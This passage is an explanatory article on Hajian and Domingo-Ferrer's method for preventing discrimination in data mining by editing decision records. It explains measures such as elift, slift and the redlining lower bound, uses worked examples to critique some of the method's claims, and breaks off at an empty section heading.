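# Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer's methodology for preventing discrimination in data mining

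## Biased decision records and the 2011 proposal for intrusion and crime detection

Discrimination prevention in data mining is a branch of computer science that aims to stop software trained on past decisions from disadvantaging people because of their sex, ethnicity, age or another legally protected trait. Sara Hajian and Josep Domingo-Ferrer, of Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona, Catalonia, developed one of the early methods between 2011 and 2013. Their method leaves the learning software unchanged and edits a table of past decisions until the rules that a program extracts from it no longer disadvantage a protected group beyond a chosen limit. They first proposed the idea in 2011, with their colleague Antoni Martínez-Ballesté, for software that looks for network intruders and criminals. They published the full methodology in *IEEE Transactions on Knowledge and Data Engineering*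 in 2013. Hajian's doctoral thesis, *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013), includes a chapter on it.

### How a program turns past decisions into rules

A bank's records of thousands of loan applications form a table with one row per applicant and columns for sex, job, credit history and the bank's decision. Data mining programs search such tables for regularities. An *item* is one attribute with one value, such as Sex=female. A set of items describes a group of records, so {Sex=female, Job=veterinarian} describes the female veterinarians. A *classification rule* connects a set of items, its premise, with a decision. One of Hajian's examples is {Sex=female, Job=veterinarian} → Credit approved=no. The arrow means that records with these items tend to get this decision, not that the items cause it.

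*Support* is the number of records that contain a given set of items (some papers use the share of all records instead). *Confidence* is the share of the records matching a rule's premise that received the rule's decision. With X for the premise and C for the decision:

conf(X → C) = supp(X, C) / supp(X)

Kamiran and Calders's *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (2011) uses a table of ten job applicants. The employer accepted four of the five men and two of the five women. Sex=female has a support of 5, and Sex=female together with a refusal has a support of 3, so the rule {Sex=female} → refused has a confidence of 3/5, or 60%. The corresponding rule for men has a confidence of 20%. A mining program usually reports only rules whose support and confidence exceed minimums the analyst sets, and a rule about three people would rarely do so.

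A program that classifies new applicants with such rules bases its decisions on the old frequencies. The calculation can't distinguish a good reason for refusing someone from a prejudice, since both produce the same pattern in the table. Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini (2010), in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, give the example of employers who keep pregnant women out of certain jobs. The records will then contain a strong association between pregnancy and refusal, which may become a general rule in the program without anyone noticing, because the rule can be buried deep in the software.

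Bias can also rest on a real correlation. Kamiran and Calders imagine a bank that cannot observe whether an applicant's family would help with the mortgage after a job loss, so it uses ethnicity as a proxy because the two correlate. This improves the bank's forecasts, but it is still illegal.

### Direct and indirect discrimination, in the research and in EU law

Hajian calls discrimination direct when decisions are based on a protected attribute, and indirect when they are based on other attributes that correlate strongly with a protected one. A mined rule can be directly discriminatory if its premise includes Ethnicity=black, and indirectly discriminatory even if its premise contains only a postcode. To detect the indirect kind, an analyst needs outside knowledge, such as census figures on who lives in that postcode.

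EU law defines direct and indirect discrimination somewhat differently from the data miners. The Council of the European Union's *Council Directive 2000/43/EC* (2000), which covers racial and ethnic origin, defines direct discrimination as treating one person less favourably than another "in a comparable situation" because of that origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when an apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice would put people of a certain origin at a particular disadvantage, unless a legitimate aim objectively justifies it and the means are appropriate and necessary. The data miners' definition of indirect discrimination has no such exception. An internet provider that suspends every customer who probes other people's machines might affect one ethnic group more than others and still act lawfully if it can show that the measure is necessary for security, which a count of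 correlations cannot determine.

The word "direct" also does not fully keep its legal meaning here. A mined rule shows that refusals are associated with a group, but not that anyone refused *on grounds of* ethnicity or that the applicants were in comparable situations. In a legal dispute, the rule would most naturally serve as evidence. The Council of the European Union's directive allows national rules to admit statistical proof of indirect discrimination, and once a complainant has established facts that suggest discrimination, the other side must prove that there was none. This shift in the burden of proof does not apply to criminal procedures, which matters because the method is meant partly for crime detection.

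### Why deleting the protected attribute is not enough

Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) had already shown in *Discrimination aware data mining* that removing the column for sex or ethnicity before a program uses the table is no guarantee against discrimination when background knowledge is available. Hajian gives the example of a bank, where postcode can predict ethnicity so well that a program without the ethnicity column reproduces the old pattern through the postcode. Refusing people by neighbourhood in this way is called redlining.

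The ten job applicants contain a small version of the problem. All three applicants for jobs in education were women, and the employer refused all three. Delete the Sex column and the rule {Job type=education} → refused remains, with a confidence of 100%, and every person it describes is a woman. (Whether the employer disliked women or had no posts in education, ten rows cannot tell.)

Kamiran and Calders measured the effect of deleting the protected attribute from four real datasets. They trained a decision tree, a classifier that sorts cases through a series of questions, on each dataset with and without the attribute, and compared the two groups' shares of favourable predictions. On census records used to predict high or low income, removing sex changed the gap between men and women from 16.48 percentage points to 16.65. This is unsurprising, since another column recorded whether a person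 was a "husband" or a "wife". The gap shrank from 11.09 points to 9.32 on German credit records, and from 40.14 to 38.07 on data about crime in US communities. Only on the 2001 Dutch census did it fall by about half, from 34.91 points to 17.92, when the tree predicted the occupational level of men and women. Deletion can therefore help considerably, but not reliably, and a large gap remained even in the Dutch case.

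Deleting the correlated columns too removes much of the useful information. In Kamiran and Calders's experiments, almost every alternative they tried gave a better balance of accuracy and equal treatment. An owner who deletes the protected column also can no longer check whether the groups fare differently.

### Pisa, Eindhoven and the loan from privacy research

Computer scientists had paid the subject little attention before 2008. The Pisa group of Dino Pedreschi, Salvatore Ruggieri and Franco Turini then used data mining to find discrimination. They extracted rules from records of past decisions and looked for contexts in which a protected group did much worse. They used rules because rules can identify such contexts. As Ruggieri and colleagues point out, a lender's decisions may look fair overall while older women almost never get a car loan, and an analyst who does not already suspect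 this has no reason to test for it.

Finding such a pattern does not stop a program from learning it. To prevent discrimination, researchers could intervene before, during or after learning. From 2009, Faisal Kamiran and Toon Calders worked on changing the training data before learning. One of their techniques swaps decisions in borderline cases. Among the ten job applicants, it changes the decision for the refused woman with the best prospects to an acceptance and that for the accepted man with the weakest prospects to a refusal, so that both sexes have an acceptance rate of 60%. Other techniques give records different weights, or duplicate some and drop others. Kamiran and Calders also worked on the learning stage, with a decision-tree method that takes the protected attribute into account when splitting the data. *Measuring Discrimination in Socially-Sensitive Decision Records* (Pedreschi,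 Ruggieri and Turini, 2009) describes a method for use after learning, which corrects the confidence values of rules that a classifier has already produced. Hajian later counted a fourth strategy, which leaves the classifier as it is and adjusts its predictions when it is used.

The Tarragona group chose to change the data before mining it. The owner can then use standard mining software without modification, and can publish the cleaned table or give it to someone else to mine. The approach also suited the group's background. Domingo-Ferrer held a UNESCO chair in data privacy, and privacy researchers had already been editing data for a decade to hide rules. For example, a supermarket that wants to share its sales records with a supplier but hide one regularity can alter a few records so that the support or confidence of the revealing rule drops below the level at which a mining program would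 report it. The difficulty is choosing records whose alteration disturbs few other rules. Hajian names this work on rule hiding as the inspiration for her own data transformations, which target unfair rules instead of secret ones.

Hajian is more critical of the Eindhoven work. She objects that earlier methods for altering training data handled a single protected attribute, considered only direct discrimination, and did not measure how much discrimination they removed or how much information they lost. The first objection is right, because Kamiran and Calders restrict themselves to one attribute with two values, so their framework cannot handle a combination such as "foreign *and* female". The other two are overstated. The Eindhoven experiments compare how the groups fare in a classifier's predictions even when the classifier is not given the protected attribute, so they also count disadvantage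 that arises through correlated columns, and they report accuracy throughout. They do not examine individual contexts or the damage to individual rules.

The groups still had close ties. In October 2011 Domingo-Ferrer signed a joint research agenda alongside computer scientists and lawyers from several countries in *Big data mining, fairness and privacy* (Pedreschi, Calders and colleagues, 2011). Pedreschi later co-supervised Hajian's thesis.

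### The internet provider's subscribers

*Discrimination prevention in data mining for intrusion and crime detection* was the Tarragona group's first paper on the subject. Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and Martínez-Ballesté wrote it for an IEEE symposium on computational intelligence in cyber security, held in Paris in April 2011. In a Spanish version, *Antidiscriminación en la detección de delitos e intrusiones* (2012), they start from the observation that banks, insurers and casinos increasingly mine data about customers and employees to detect intrusion, fraud or crime, often outsourcing some or all of the work. They argue that suspicion should be based on objective misbehaviour and not on sex, race or religion. To their knowledge, nobody had dealt with discrimination in cybersecurity before.

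Their running example is a table of subscriber data that an internet provider uses to spot possible attackers among its customers. It has columns for gender, age, postcode and ethnicity. Three more columns record how much the subscriber downloads per month and whether they use peer-to-peer file sharing or a port scanner, a program that probes computers for open network connections. The last column is the label, Intruder=yes or no. If the records are biased against young people, a system that learns from them could wrongly classify most young subscribers as potential intruders.

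One example is the rule {Ethnicity=black, Postcode=43700} → Intruder=yes. Black subscribers in that postcode are labelled intruders 1.46 times as often as subscribers there in general, which exceeds the illustrative limit of 1.4. Hajian and colleagues ask whether behaviour accounts for the difference. If nearly all of these black subscribers use port scanners, and port-scanner users in the same postcode are labelled intruders about as often, the provider can answer that it flagged the scanning and not the ethnicity. Direct discrimination can therefore be tested for justification, which the definition of indirect discrimination leaves out. Where no such explanation holds, the provider edits the records until the rule falls below the limit or the explanation becomes good enough.

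How convincing this is depends on the explanatory trait. The 2011 paper treats port scanning as an unbiased sign of a potential intruder, though network administrators scan ports as part of their job. The "intruder" label is a harder problem, because the paper does not explain how the provider assigned it. In a loan file, the label records the bank's decision, and if the bank was prejudiced, changing "refused" to "approved" corrects a decision that should have gone the other way. "Intruder" is supposed to be a fact about the subscriber. If the label reflects whom the provider chose to investigate, it may be as biased as any loan refusal. If it reflects confirmed attacks, changing a "yes" to a "no" teaches the system to overlook a real attack. The method cannot distinguish between these cases.

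When detection systems exchange reports about intruders to improve one another's models, one biased system could also pass its bias on to all the others. Hajian and colleagues therefore want each system to clean its reports before sharing them. This is perhaps the best argument for correcting the data, since a correction inside one operator's software would not help the recipients of its reports.

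The proposal was not tested on real intrusion data. For the Spanish version, Hajian and colleagues ran their tests on the German Credit dataset, a standard file on 1,000 bank customers, with foreign workers, women who were not single and people over 50 as the protected groups. It is unclear whether the Paris paper contained any experiments. Hajian and colleagues write in the Spanish version that it included experiments on real data, but Hajian writes in her thesis that it "gave no experimental results". The thesis is more specific, since it contrasts the Paris paper with another 2011 paper that did have preliminary results, and a mistaken reference in the Spanish version would explain the conflict. Neither account mentions a test on intrusion or crime records.

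The subscriber proposal also doesn't address indirect discrimination through postcodes. Hajian and colleagues acknowledge that a rule about postcode 43700 could discriminate if most subscribers living there are black, but they assume for their purposes that every rule without a protected item is harmless. A provider could therefore follow the procedure exactly and still keep such a rule. Hajian, Domingo-Ferrer and Martínez-Ballesté had by then begun to address this case in their other 2011 paper, *Rule Protection for Indirect Discrimination Prevention in Data Mining*, which uses loans and insurance premiums as examples rather than intrusion detection.

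## How discrimination is defined and measured in decision rules

Before a bank or internet provider edits its records, it needs a test that tells discriminatory rules from harmless ones. The test must also cover rules that mention no protected group, such as the one about postcode 43700. Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini, in Pisa, devised measures in 2008 and 2009 to find discrimination in past decisions. Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer, in Tarragona, use the same measures to set targets that the edited records must meet.

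### Rules that name a protected group

The analyst starts with a list of protected groups. A mined rule that names one of them has the form A, B → C, where A is the protected group, B the context and C the unfavourable decision. In the rule about female veterinarians, A stands for women, B for veterinarians and C for refusal. Hajian calls such a rule potentially discriminatory. A rule that names no protected group, such as {Credit history=paid late, Job=veterinarian} → Credit approved=no, is potentially non-discriminatory. Both labels are provisional, because the bank may refuse male veterinarians as often as female ones, and a rule that names no protected group may still amount to redlining.

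The list can include combinations of traits. Ruggieri and colleagues argue that a combination may put people at a disadvantage even when none of its traits does so alone. They compare this with the superstition that it is unlucky when a black cat crosses your path, which people can hold without having anything against cats, the color black or path-crossing separately. Any overlap between protected groups, such as foreign workers over 52 in the German Credit data, therefore also counts as a protected group.

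### Comparing refusal rates

*Extended lift*, or elift, is the group's refusal rate in a context divided by the refusal rate of everyone in that context, including the group itself. *Selection lift*, or slift, has the same numerator but divides by the refusal rate of the people outside the group (written ¬A):

elift(A, B → C) = conf(A, B → C) / conf(B → C)

slift(A, B → C) = conf(A, B → C) / conf(¬A, B → C)

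Both measures equal 1 when the group fares the same as the people it is compared with. In one of Hajian's examples, 81 veterinarians apply for credit. The bank refuses 20 of the 34 women (58.8%) and 19 of the 47 men (40.4%), or 39 of all 81 applicants (48.1%). Slift is 58.8/40.4, or about 1.45, and elift is 58.8/48.1, or about 1.22.

The analyst then chooses a threshold, α. A rule that scores below α is *α-protective* and can stay, while a rule that scores α or more is *α-discriminatory*. With α = 1.25, the veterinarian rule is discriminatory by slift but acceptable by elift, even though the bank's decisions are the same. Hajian's definition allows either measure. She uses slift for the veterinarians, but mainly elift to work out how to edit the records.

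Several other comparisons are possible with the same four counts:

| Measure | Comparison | Female veterinarians | Possible discrimination if |
|---|---|---|---|
| elift | group's refusal rate ÷ everyone's | 1.22 | above 1 |
| slift | group's refusal rate ÷ other people's | 1.45 | above 1 |
| slift_d | group's refusal rate − other people's | 18.4 points | above 0 |
| slift_c | group's approval rate ÷ other people's | 0.69 | below 1 |
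| olift | group's odds of refusal ÷ other people's | 2.11 | above 1 |

According to Hajian, UK law mostly refers to the difference in rates, the EU Court of Justice has emphasised slift more, and US courts mainly use the ratio of approval rates. Contrasted lift, or *clift*, compares a group with the most favoured group instead of with everyone else, which matters for attributes such as race that have more than two values. The choice of measure affects which rules rank as most discriminatory. When the Pisa group ranked rules by each measure, the rankings by slift and by the ratio of approval rates differed most.

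None of these measures accounts for how many people a rule describes. By a standard test for two proportions, a gap at least as wide as the one in the example would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the bank treated male and female veterinarians alike. Ruggieri and colleagues found a more extreme case in the German Credit data. Among the 18 people who had held their job for one to four years and had large savings, elift for older people was 9. Two of the 18 had a bad credit rating, and both were older. Lowering the minimum support produced more rules of this kind and higher scores. The Pisa group later added confidence intervals and significance tests, but as Hajian notes, such tests rank rules by how unlikely they would be under equal treatment, not by how severe the disadvantage is.

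### Why elift is weak for large groups

Elift compares a group with a population that includes the group. The larger the group, the more it is compared with itself. Writing out the confidences as counts and rearranging them shows how much this matters:

elift = [supp(A, B, C) / supp(A, B)] ÷ [supp(B, C) / supp(B)]

= [supp(A, B, C) / supp(B, C)] ÷ [supp(A, B) / supp(B)]

The second line is the group's share of the refusals divided by its share of the context. Ruggieri and colleagues use this identity to connect elift with the legal idea that a group is over-represented among the people disadvantaged. A group's share of the refusals can't exceed 100%, so elift can't exceed 1 divided by the group's share of the context. For a group that makes up 90% of the context, the maximum is 1/0.9, or about 1.11.

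Suppose 90 women and 10 men apply for nursing jobs, and the employer rejects 45 of the women and none of the men. Elift is 50%/45%, or 1.11, so the employer passes at a threshold of α = 1.25. Slift cannot be calculated here because Hajian's definition requires the men's rejection rate to be positive, and it is zero. If the employer also rejects one man, slift is 5 and elift is 1.09.

The two measures are connected by the group's share of the context, s:

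elift = 1 / (s + (1 − s) / slift)

A group that makes up a tenth of the context reaches an elift of 1.25 when its refusal rate is about 1.29 times that of the others. For a group that makes up half, the rate must be 1.67 times as high, and for three quarters, 5 times. Above 80%, no disparity is large enough to reach 1.25. Elift therefore works reasonably well for small minorities but poorly for women in most contexts, and a single α for all groups protects large groups less than small ones. One advantage of elift is that it needs only the overall refusal rate for comparison, which an analyst may know even when the records do not show who belongs to the protected group.

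### Does 1.25 express the US four-fifths rule?

Hajian describes α as an acceptable level of discrimination "according to laws and regulations". As an example, she quotes a US rule under which a selection rate below four-fifths of the rate for the most successful group generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. She writes that this amounts to using clift with α = 1.25, which is the reciprocal of 4/5.

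The conversion is wrong because clift compares refusal rates, not selection rates. If a bank refuses 10% of women and 5% of men, slift is 2 (and so is clift, as there are only two groups), which exceeds the 1.25 threshold. But the selection rates are 90% and 95%, a ratio of 0.95, which satisfies the four-fifths rule. If an employer rejects 80% of women and 70% of men, slift is 1.14, below the 1.25 threshold, but the women's selection rate of 20% is only two-thirds of the men's 30%, which fails the four-fifths rule. The two tests have the same boundary only where the refusal rates are about 56% and 44%. Applying 1.25 to refusals is therefore stricter than the US rule when most applicants are accepted and more lenient when most are refused, as in hiring for a popular job.

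Ruggieri and colleagues had noticed a version of this problem. Among certain applicants for used-car loans in the German data, 84.6% of women who were not single had a good credit rating, against 96.3% of all applicants in that group. The ratio of good ratings is 0.88, which looks mild, but the ratio of bad ratings is 15.4% to 3.7%, or 4.15. Their "strong" α-protection requires the rules for both outcomes to score below α, so that an analyst can't miss a disparity by checking only the good outcome. This makes the test stricter but does not make it equivalent to the four-fifths rule.

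Hajian also wrongly attributes the four-fifths rule to the Equal Pay Act of 1963, which requires equal pay for men and women doing equal work and has no provision on selection rates by race. The wording comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies adopted in 1978. The Guidelines treat four-fifths as a rule of thumb. A smaller difference can count as adverse impact if it is statistically and practically significant, and a larger one may not count if it is based on small numbers. The female veterinarians would be an arguable case, with a selection ratio of 0.69 but only 81 applicants in all.

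The four-fifths rule may not last, even as a rule of thumb. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which enforces US employment discrimination law, has sent the White House a proposal to rescind decades-old guidelines meant to help employers avoid inadvertent discrimination in hiring. These appear to be the 1978 Guidelines, the official source of the four-fifths figure. Withdrawing them would remove that source but would not repeal the ban on unjustified disparate impact, which Congress wrote into the Civil Rights Act in 1991.

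It is safer to treat α as a setting that the analyst must justify. Ruggieri and colleagues call it a user threshold and set it to 3 in their examples, while Hajian's experiments use values from 1.2 to 1.7.

### Redlining rules and the lower bound

A rule that names no protected group has the form D, B → C, where D is an unprotected trait such as a postcode. Such a rule has no elift that would reveal discrimination. But an analyst who knows how closely D and a protected group A overlap may be able to show by simple counting that the group must have a high refusal rate.

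Suppose 200 people in a city apply for a loan and the bank refuses 70 of them, or 35%. Sixty of the applicants are foreign, but the bank's file doesn't record nationality, so nobody can look up how many foreigners it refused. Fifty applicants live in one postcode, 45 of them foreign, and the bank refuses 40 of the 50. Only five applicants there are not foreign, so at least 35 of the 40 refusals went to foreigners. The bank therefore refused at least 35 of the 60 foreign applicants, or 58.3%, and elift for foreigners is at least 58.3/35, or 1.67.

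Ruggieri and colleagues proved the general version, which Hajian adopts. It uses four proportions:

- γ = conf(D, B → C), the refusal rate in the postcode (40/50 = 0.8)
- δ = conf(B → C), the refusal rate in the whole context (70/200 = 0.35)
- β₁ = conf(A, B → D), the share of the group that lives in the postcode (45/60 = 0.75)
- β₂ = conf(D, B → A), the share of the postcode's residents who belong to the group (45/50 = 0.9)

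The *extended lower bound*, elb, is then:

elb = (β₁ / β₂) × (β₂ + γ − 1) / δ

The term β₂ + γ − 1 is the smallest possible share of residents who are both foreign and refused, here 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7, or 35 of 50. Multiplying by β₁/β₂ converts this into a share of all foreign applicants, and dividing by δ gives 1.67 again. If β₂ + γ − 1 is negative, elb is zero. A rule about an unprotected trait is a *redlining rule* if its elb is at least α. With α = 1.25, {Postcode} → refused is a redlining rule, and the rule it implies, {Foreign} → refused, is indirectly discriminatory.

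The bound weakens quickly as the overlap shrinks. If only 25 of the 50 residents were foreign, the bank could have refused all 25 of the others, which leaves at least 15 foreigners among the 40 refusals. Fifteen of the 60 foreign applicants is 25%, and elb drops to 0.71, too low to prove any disadvantage. With ten foreign residents or fewer, all 40 refusals could have gone to other people, and elb is zero. The bound also falls if most of the group lives elsewhere. If 150 of the 200 applicants were foreign and the other figures stayed as in the first example, the same 35 refusals would imply a refusal rate for foreigners of at least 23%, which is below the city's average.

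A low elb does not show that the group fares well, since the bank might still have refused every foreigner it could. Hajian nevertheless calls any rule "legitimate" if current background knowledge fails to expose it as redlining. Better census data could change a rule's label from legitimate to redlining. The label is therefore risky when the method later uses such rules to explain away apparent discrimination.

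The bound can be tight when the information is good. Ruggieri and colleagues tested it on a group of German bank customers in which 16.7% of younger people had a bad credit rating, compared with 2.7% of the whole group. Of the younger people, 95% were women who were not single, and at least 70% of such women were young. The theorem therefore gives an elift of at least 3.19 for these women, and the actual value was 3.37. But the bound is sensitive to errors, especially in β₂. Knowing β₁ only to within 5% lowers the bound to 3.03, while the same uncertainty about β₂ lowers it to 1.93.

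Obtaining background knowledge is the larger practical difficulty. Ruggieri and colleagues tested the method with 2.1 million correlations extracted from the German data itself, but they expect a real analyst to have thousands at most. With all the correlations that met their lowest support limit, they could infer 390 rules at a strong threshold of 4. When they allowed only correlations with up to three items in the premise, the best result was two rules at 2.45. Census tables are usually this coarse, so the method would probably miss much redlining in practice.

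Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer's method can also take its background knowledge from the table itself if the table still contains the protected column. The analyst can then measure the group's disadvantage from its exact refusal rate instead of relying on a bound. The redlining rule still helps identify the trait through which a program could reproduce the disadvantage after someone deletes the column.

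### Association and cause

All of these measures compare frequencies, and a difference in frequencies can have causes other than the applicant's sex or origin. Suppose a bank rejects 60% of loan applications for new veterinary practices and 20% of those for equipment, regardless of sex. Of 100 women, 80 apply for a practice loan and 20 for an equipment loan, while of 100 men, 20 apply for a practice loan and 80 for an equipment loan. The bank then rejects 52 women and 28 men, which gives a slift of 1.86 and an elift of 1.3. Both exceed 1.25, although men and women who apply for the same type of loan have the same chances.

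A high score can arise even where nobody has made a decision about the group. Ruggieri and colleagues applied elift to records of whether bank clients had repaid their loans. Among clients in high-crime districts who had no credit card and a loan of 30 to 42 months, those over 56 had repayment problems 6.17 times as often as the average. They say these records contain no discriminatory decisions, and they treat such results as a warning about rules a bank should not adopt, even if those rules predict repayment problems well.

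Hajian later took up the causal objection in *Exposing the probabilistic causal structure of discrimination* (2017), where she, Francesco Bonchi and colleagues argue that legally valid proof of discrimination requires evidence of causality, whereas existing methods essentially measure correlation. They build a network of arrows between traits and decisions, using the philosopher Patrick Suppes's criteria that a cause must precede its effect and make it more probable. They then simulate random walks along the arrows from a protected group and count how often a walk reaches the unfavourable decision before the favourable one. The network is meant to leave out correlations that other traits account for, but it depends on the order in which the analyst places the traits and on whether the table contains the relevant ones.

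Lu Zhang, Yongkai Wu and Xintao Wu (2017), in *A Causal Framework for Discovering and Removing Direct and Indirect Discrimination*, use a causal diagram to separate the routes by which a protected trait can influence a decision. An effect that goes straight from the trait to the decision is direct discrimination. An effect that passes through an unjustified proxy, such as a postcode, is indirect discrimination. Effects through justified traits do not count as discrimination. Like the Tarragona group, they alter the data to remove the unwanted effects. In the veterinary example, they would count the effect through the type of loan only if the analyst considered loan type an unjustified proxy. For some diagrams, ordinary records do not contain enough information to calculate the effect along a particular route.

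The rule-based approach can partly address this, because an analyst can add the type of loan to the context. Within each type slift is 1, and the apparent discrimination disappears. But the broader rule about female veterinarians remains on the list with its score of 1.86, and the method will edit records to lower it unless the analyst accepts the type of loan as an explanation. A narrower context can also hide discrimination, as it would if bank staff had steered women towards the riskier loans. To tell whether the type of loan explains the disparity or hides discrimination, an analyst needs to know how the loans came about, which can't be learned from frequencies alone.

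Defenders of the simpler measures can also point out that a program trained on the records will use an association whatever its cause. If the aim is to keep a disparity out of future decisions, it may be reasonable to limit the association itself, and elift and slift do this without a causal diagram that others could dispute. This argument supports using the measures to limit a program's output. It gives much less support to the claim that a rule above α shows past discrimination, or that the records behind it are wrong and need correcting.

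## How the records are changed

Once the measures have produced a list of discriminatory and redlining rules, Hajian and Domingo-Ferrer's methodology gives the data owner two ways to edit the records. *Rule protection* changes records until a rule's score falls below the threshold α. *Rule generalization* changes them until a legitimate requirement, such as work experience, accounts for the rule. Both alter entries in existing rows without changing the number of rows.

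### Direct rule protection

The requirement that elift stay below α can be rearranged as:

conf(A, B → C) < α × conf(B → C)

The data owner can lower the refusal rate for women, the protected group, or raise the overall refusal rate it is compared with. Method 1 changes the sex on some approved men's records to female. This lowers the women's refusal rate because the group grows while its number of refusals stays the same. The overall refusal rate doesn't change. Method 2 also alters approved men's records, but it changes the decision to a refusal, which raises the overall rate and narrows the gap between it and the women's rate.

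The female veterinarians' elift of 1.22 exceeds the threshold α = 1.1. To bring it below the threshold, either their refusal rate must fall below 53.0% or the rate for all veterinarians must rise above 53.5%. Both methods leave the women's 20 refusals unchanged. Method 1 relabels four approved men as women, which gives 20 refusals among 38 women (52.6%) and an elift of 1.09. Method 2 changes five men's decisions from approved to refused, which gives 44 refusals among 81 applicants (54.3%) and an elift of 1.08.

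### Choosing the records

The table has 28 approved male veterinarians, and the program needs to change only four or five of their records. For each candidate record, it counts the mined rules whose premise the record matches, which Hajian calls the record's impact. It starts with the records with the lowest impact, because changing a record can alter the confidence of every rule whose premise it matches. Changing the record of a man with an unusual combination of traits therefore affects fewer rules than changing a typical one. The program recalculates after each change and stops as soon as the rule passes.

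The count is a rough guide because it gives a rule just below the threshold the same weight as one far below it. In Method 1, it also covers only the premises a record matched before the change, so it leaves out the rules about women that the record newly matches afterwards.

The method also doesn't take into account whether the applicant deserved the loan. Kamiran and Calders's swapping technique starts by changing the record of the accepted man with the weakest prospects to a refusal, whereas this method may start with a well-qualified man who has an uncommon work history. That makes sense if the aim is to preserve the other rules, but the changed records don't show what an unbiased bank would have decided.

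### Rule generalization

Suppose someone complains that an employer in New York rejects foreign workers unusually often. The employer answers that it rejects people with little experience, and that most of the foreign applicants have little. Hajian tests such answers with two conditions adapted from the Pisa group. D is the legitimate trait, here low experience, and d is a number close to 1 (at least 0.8 in her procedure):

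1. conf(D, B → C) ≥ d × conf(A, B → C)
2. conf(A, B → D) ≥ d

The first condition requires the employer to reject inexperienced applicants about as often as foreign ones. The second requires nearly all the foreign applicants to be inexperienced. If both hold, the program accepts the explanation and changes nothing. If only the second holds, it changes rejections to job offers in the records of foreign applicants who have experience, until the first holds too.

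For example, suppose 90 of 100 foreign applicants have little experience. The employer rejects 70 of the 100 foreigners and 60% of all inexperienced applicants. With d = 0.9, the foreigners' rejection rate may be at most 66.7%, so the procedure changes the records of four experienced foreigners from rejected to hired. It is the only main procedure in the methodology that improves the recorded outcomes of protected people, and it selects those whose rejection cannot be explained by inexperience.

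But the second condition limits the number of such people, in this case to at most ten. If the employer rejected only half of all inexperienced applicants, the program would need 15 changes and could run out of records, and the published procedure has no step for that.

A poor explanation can also pass the test, because the inexperienced applicants in the first condition include the foreign ones. Hajian applies the test to the veterinarians, with late repayment of earlier loans as the legitimate trait. In her example, 31 of the 34 women had repaid late, which satisfies the second condition at d = 0.9. Her other figures cannot all be right, because she counts 52 refusals among the 64 late payers although the bank refused only 39 veterinarians in total.

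Yet 34 refusals would be enough for late payment to pass the test as the explanation, even if the bank had refused 20 of the 31 late-paying women (65%) and 14 of the 33 late-paying men (42%). That gap is wider than the one among veterinarians as a whole. The program could catch this through a separate rule about late-paying female veterinarians, which would have an elift of 1.21, but only if that rule had enough support to appear on the list.

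Where rule generalization is possible, the program compares it with direct rule protection and uses the method with the smaller gap in confidence to close. If no legitimate trait satisfies the second condition, it uses direct rule protection. The relative size of the gaps therefore determines whether protected people gain approvals or other people receive refusals.

The 2011 design for intrusion detection also let the provider repair the second condition. If too few black subscribers had used port scanners for that to explain their intruder labels, Hajian and colleagues proposed changing the port-scanner entry from "no" to "yes" in some of those subscribers' records.

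The 2013 version drops this step because recording more people as port scanners can lower the share of port scanners labelled intruders, which may break the first condition. The provider could avoid this by choosing only subscribers already labelled intruders, which would raise the share. A better reason to drop the step is that it falsely records suspicious behaviour to justify suspecting people.

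### Indirect rule protection

Redlining rules need a different repair, which Hajian and colleagues introduced in their second 2011 paper. In the postcode example, the lower bound elb was 1.67, above the threshold of 1.25.

The two methods work like the direct ones but change only the records of people who live outside the postcode. Method 1 relabels 21 approved non-foreigners as foreign, so that a smaller share of foreigners appears to live in the postcode. Method 2 changes the decision for 24 approved non-foreigners to a refusal. That raises the city's refusals from 70 to 94 of 200, or 47%, and lowers elb to 1.24.

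The bank needs a nationality column to find non-foreigners, and its file lacked one in the original example. Census figures are enough to detect redlining but not to repair it this way.

A more serious weakness is that both methods deliberately leave the refusal rate in the postcode unchanged. A program that learns from the edited table will still find {Postcode} → refused, with the same 80% confidence. The only reason the rule no longer counts as redlining is that the bank now appears to refuse more people, or to have more foreign applicants, elsewhere. In Method 2, elb would fall just as far if some of the 24 were foreigners, because it depends on the city's refusal rate, not on who received the extra refusals.

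### Combining direct and indirect protection

A data owner who wants to remove both direct and indirect discrimination must ensure that one repair does not undo the other. Hajian's first lemma rules out Method 1 for direct protection because that method may relabel a resident of the postcode as foreign. Relabelling one approved non-foreign resident this way raises the share of foreigners living there and increases elb from 1.67 to 1.69.

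By Hajian's second lemma, the two versions of Method 2 are compatible. Both raise the overall refusal rate, and direct protection may change any record that indirect protection may change. Indirect protection therefore helps direct protection, while direct protection is "at worst neutral" for indirect protection. The combined procedure starts with the redlining rules and then handles the remaining direct rules, turning approvals into refusals in every edit.

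The claim of neutrality is wrong. In her proof, Hajian considers the worst case, where the newly refused people live in the postcode, and asserts that both sides of the relevant inequality then rise by the same amount. But if the bank refuses one more non-foreign resident of the postcode, refusals there rise from 40 to 41, and the formula's lower bound on how many of them are foreigners rises from 35 to 36. The city's total rises from 70 to 71, and elb again rises from 1.67 to 1.69.

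The damage is limited because elb cannot exceed the group's actual elift when both are computed from the same table, and direct protection continues until that elift is below α. But the same safeguard would apply to Method 1, so the lemmas are a weaker reason to exclude it than they seem.

### Can one repair undo another?

Hajian also claims more broadly that repairing one rule never harms the protection of another. Her reasons are that every repair makes the same kind of change and that no two rules on the list are identical. Neither reason is sufficient if the owner protects more than one group.

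Suppose that age is protected as well as sex, and that 30 of the 81 veterinarians are young. Suppose also that the bank refused 15 of these 30, so elift for young people is 1.04, below the threshold of α = 1.1. If the five men whose records Method 2 changes to refusals are all young, the records now show 20 refusals among the 30, and elift rises to 1.23. Correcting the rule about women has created a discriminatory rule about young people. The program will not correct this new rule, because it works through a list made before the editing began.

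For Method 2 and direct discrimination, the claim holds with a single protected group, because refusing people outside the group can raise the overall refusal rate in a context but not the group's own rate. With several groups, it would hold if the program refused only people who belong to none of them, here older men. Hajian's procedure has no such restriction, and if one were added, all the new refusals would fall on fewer people.

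### The levelling-down objection

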